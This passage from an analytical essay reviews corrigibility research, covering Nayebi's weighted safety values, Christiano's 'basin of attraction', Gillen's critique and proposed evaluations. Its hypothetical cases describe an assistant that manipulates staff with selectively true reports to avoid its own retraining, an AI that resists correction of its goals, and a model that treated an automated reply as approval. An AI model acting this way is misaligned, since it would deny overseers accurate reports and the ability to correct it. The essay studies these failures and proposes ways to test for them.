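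Nayebi keeps the task but ranks it last. The agent scores each outcome on five scales: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding lasting side effects, and the task. Suppose their weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score ranges from −1 to 1. Acting without waiting for approval changes the deference score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 2 × 10 = 20 points. Waiting already keeps the switch usable, so acting could add at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for side effects and 2 for the task. The agent waits because these gains add up to only 19 points.

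This guarantee covers the scales as the designer wrote them. The truthfulness scale requires every sentence to be true, so a report made of carefully chosen facts gets full marks. The side-effects scale could penalise the report's influence on staff only if the designer lists staff opinions among the things to protect, and it might then penalise frank reports too. Nayebi does suggest protecting the agent's own values, so that the agent won't alter them or get people to alter them. This could count against the assistant if it gave an honest report that led staff to retrain it.

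If the agent learns the scales from data, Nayebi bounds the probability of a failure in a single step by

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × scoring error),

where each Δ is the margin by which a safety scale outweighs what the agent could gain by violating it. With the weights above, and a smallest side-effect penalty of one half, the margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, and the bracket comes to 3.2. To keep failures below 1%, even a perfect planner would need a scoring error below 0.0008 points. Multiplying all the weights wouldn't help, because it would multiply the error as well.

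The scoring error in this formula is the largest error across all possible histories. An assessor can measure the average error on test cases, but not the largest error in situations that arise only after the system has revised its concepts. The earlier version of the work, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), acknowledges that the remaining challenge is to learn accurate scales, which shifts the risk to data coverage and evaluation quality. Ranking the values therefore handles a competing goal well but leaves the first step of the argument in place.

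Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will ever stop being corrigible. But checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Carlsmith argues less formally that an AI pursuing its own long-term goals with great power would need those goals to be exactly right, but that developers can aim instead for an AI that follows instructions safely. Its safety would come mainly from a disposition to reject certain actions, which doesn't have to be perfect. An image classifier can be reliable enough in use even if it misjudges odd pictures that a person would judge correctly. Similarly, the AI has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, which is much easier than behaving safely on every conceivable input.

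An assistant like this would have little long-term interest in keeping orders high. A blunt rule against writing to staff about its own retraining unless they ask could also hold up despite much confusion about what "manipulation" means. This seems the best of the replies for systems of moderate ability. Carlsmith adds that an AI with even some long-term goals may look for the nearest plan that its rules don't forbid, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power when their motivations are strange. Another of his essays, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, concedes that ruling out rogue behaviour can sometimes be philosophically subtle even for AIs that follow instructions. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* still rates instruction-following as easier than giving an AI human values, though its author is less optimistic about it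 than before.

Carlsmith also argues that if models' misbehaviour counts as evidence that alignment is hard, their good behaviour in unfamiliar situations should count as evidence that it is easier. That is fair, and current models do mostly follow instructions. But in the UK tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes took an automated reply as approval, and permission is one of the concepts that safe instruction-following most depends on.

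### Whether an almost corrigible AI repairs itself

Christiano has argued that corrigibility needn't be perfect at the start. An agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would like it to understand them better, so it will help people improve it and will build successors that are more corrigible. He described this as a broad "basin of attraction", in which any system that starts out corrigible enough becomes more so over time.

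Whether an AI is "close enough" to corrigible depends on which errors remain. In an online exchange, Byrnes imagined an AI that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it won't let Amazonian frogs go extinct. It would pass almost any test of obedience and still resist the removal of the exception. His critic imagined an agent whose definition of corrigibility was 95% correct, and expected it to help people reach 100%. Both can be right about different errors. If the shopping assistant has the wrong idea of "groceries", the staff will notice and it will accept the correction, but if it has the wrong idea of "manipulation", it may prevent them from ever asking for one.

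In the discussion below Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility*, Christiano proposed testing this by asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says that it wants you to believe something, you can tell it not to influence you in ways you don't endorse, and it will stop. If it hides its aim, further questions should expose inconsistencies unless it constructs an elaborate set of lies, which would be a blatant failure of corrigibility. Armstrong answered that the valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as possible. The shopping assistant could likewise sincerely say that it was giving staff accurate information for their decision.

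The test should catch a system that knows it is manipulating someone. It is much less likely to catch one that has changed what it means by "manipulation". For such a system, a specific question, such as "Which facts did you leave out, and would they have changed our minds?", would work better than a general one.

Wei Dai, another participant, asked which version of the user the AI should be corrigible to, and Christiano said the current one. Dai replied that the basin then moves whenever the AI changes the user, and nothing pulls either of them back to where they started. Dai develops the point in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, arguing that the overseer may already have distorted values, such as a dislike of arguments against their own beliefs. A corrigible AI will serve those values, so the two will reach a good outcome only if people's values also tend to correct themselves.

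Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), objects to the engineering behind the idea. He compares it to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive a storm after ten years at sea, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak they can find there. After that, they learn nothing from more tests on the lake, and they need a theory of how storms and rust differ from calm fresh water. The AI's equivalent of the storm comes after it has run large research projects, improved its own methods and thought hard about why it does what it does. Developers can train away each fault they see, but they may only be teaching the AI to pass their tests.

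A commenter asked why the AI couldn't notice a problem as it began and tell someone. Gillen thought such changes usually happen too quickly for that, as when people examine a habit and immediately stop endorsing it. The commenter pointed out that people often take years to lose their religious faith and have doubts along the way that they could report. Gillen accepted that some changes could be gradual enough to report, such as the AI's growing awareness of how little its overseer knows.

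Gillen is nearly certain that this way of developing AI will fail to preserve corrigibility. He bases this on imagining, in detail, the faults that testing would miss and judging how likely each one is. This helps find faults but only weakly supports a probability, as he partly acknowledges when he warns that looking for flaws can lead people to overestimate them. The analogy does show that passing ordinary tests is poor evidence that corrigibility will survive reflection, unless the tests include some reflection.

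Byrnes and his critic also disagreed about whether any of this is specific to corrigibility. In Byrnes's example, an AI learns how much its supervisor loves her best friend, comes to care about the friend too, and resolves to help the supervisor with everything except hurting the friend. The critic considered this ordinary goal drift, which could also happen to an AI built to make money. That AI might decide that it would earn more if it enjoyed its work, alter itself to enjoy it, and end up working for free. On this view, more intelligent agents should be better at keeping their goals stable, just as an adult surrounded by buttons that scramble the brain would avoid pressing them, while a toddler would not.

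Byrnes agreed that drift is a general problem. He doubted that an AI would learn to prevent it before it became dangerous, since an agent can't know how a thought will affect its goals until it has had the thought. He raised the problem because people had claimed that corrigibility solves it.

Corrigibility seems more vulnerable to reflection than most goals because the meaning of "manipulation" may change when an AI revises its theory of human choice, while a bank balance means much the same before and after. But it also seems safer in one respect, since a corrigible AI that suspects its goals are drifting has a reason to tell someone, and an AI that only wants money does not. The fourth step of the argument matters because it leads the assistant to believe that it has merely understood its goal better, so it suspects no drift and has nothing to report.

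### What an assessor could measure now

| Step | Support so far | A possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Several extensions fit the training | Models disagree about similar written rules | Verdicts on borderline cases |
| Reflection forces a choice | Argument only | The same verdicts before and after long reasoning about people |
| Something favours the looser extension | Experiments on requests and rules, but not on corrigibility | Verdicts when each reading in turn helps the model's task |
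| The wish to keep its goals doesn't prevent the change | Argument only | Whether the model reports the change without being asked |

An assessor could ask a model which of a set of true messages, all written to influence a decision, are manipulative. The model would then work through a long task about how advice and advertising change people's minds, and judge a second, similar set. Another copy would judge the same two sets but spend as long on tax law in between. If the first copy judged 30% of the messages not manipulative before the task and 45% afterwards, while the other copy stayed at 30%, the first copy's change would be 15 percentage points. With 300 messages in each set, the margin of error on that change would be about 8 points, so the result would be good evidence that reasoning about people had loosened the model's concept of manipulation.

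A model's stated judgments may not match its behaviour, so the assessor could give it a file of facts and ask for two reports to staff, one on whether to retrain the model itself and one on whether to retrain another system with the same record. Readers who had seen the whole file would compare what each report left out. If the model omitted more of the unfavourable facts from the report on its own retraining, its assurance that it never manipulates anyone would be weak evidence.

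Potham and Harms propose testing whether models of different sizes obey shutdown orders in varied settings, accept changes to their goals, and stay corrigible over long periods of operation. These tests are worth running, but most measure how a model responds to an order it has already received. The assistant in the example of the cancelled retraining would have passed them all.

The claim that small errors correct themselves is testable too. Researchers could train a model to misjudge 10% of borderline cases, have it help them find and repair the fault over several rounds, and test each new version on cases that neither the model nor the people repairing it had seen. If the error on those cases fell to 6% and then 3%, that would support Christiano. If the faults visible to the researchers disappeared but the error on unseen cases stayed near 10%, that would support Gillen.

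A model may recognise such tests, and an afternoon's test can induce far less reflection than months of research on its own design would. Even a small loosening of the model's concepts would therefore be informative. If the concepts stayed the same, the assessor would have evidence only about the kinds of reflection the test included.
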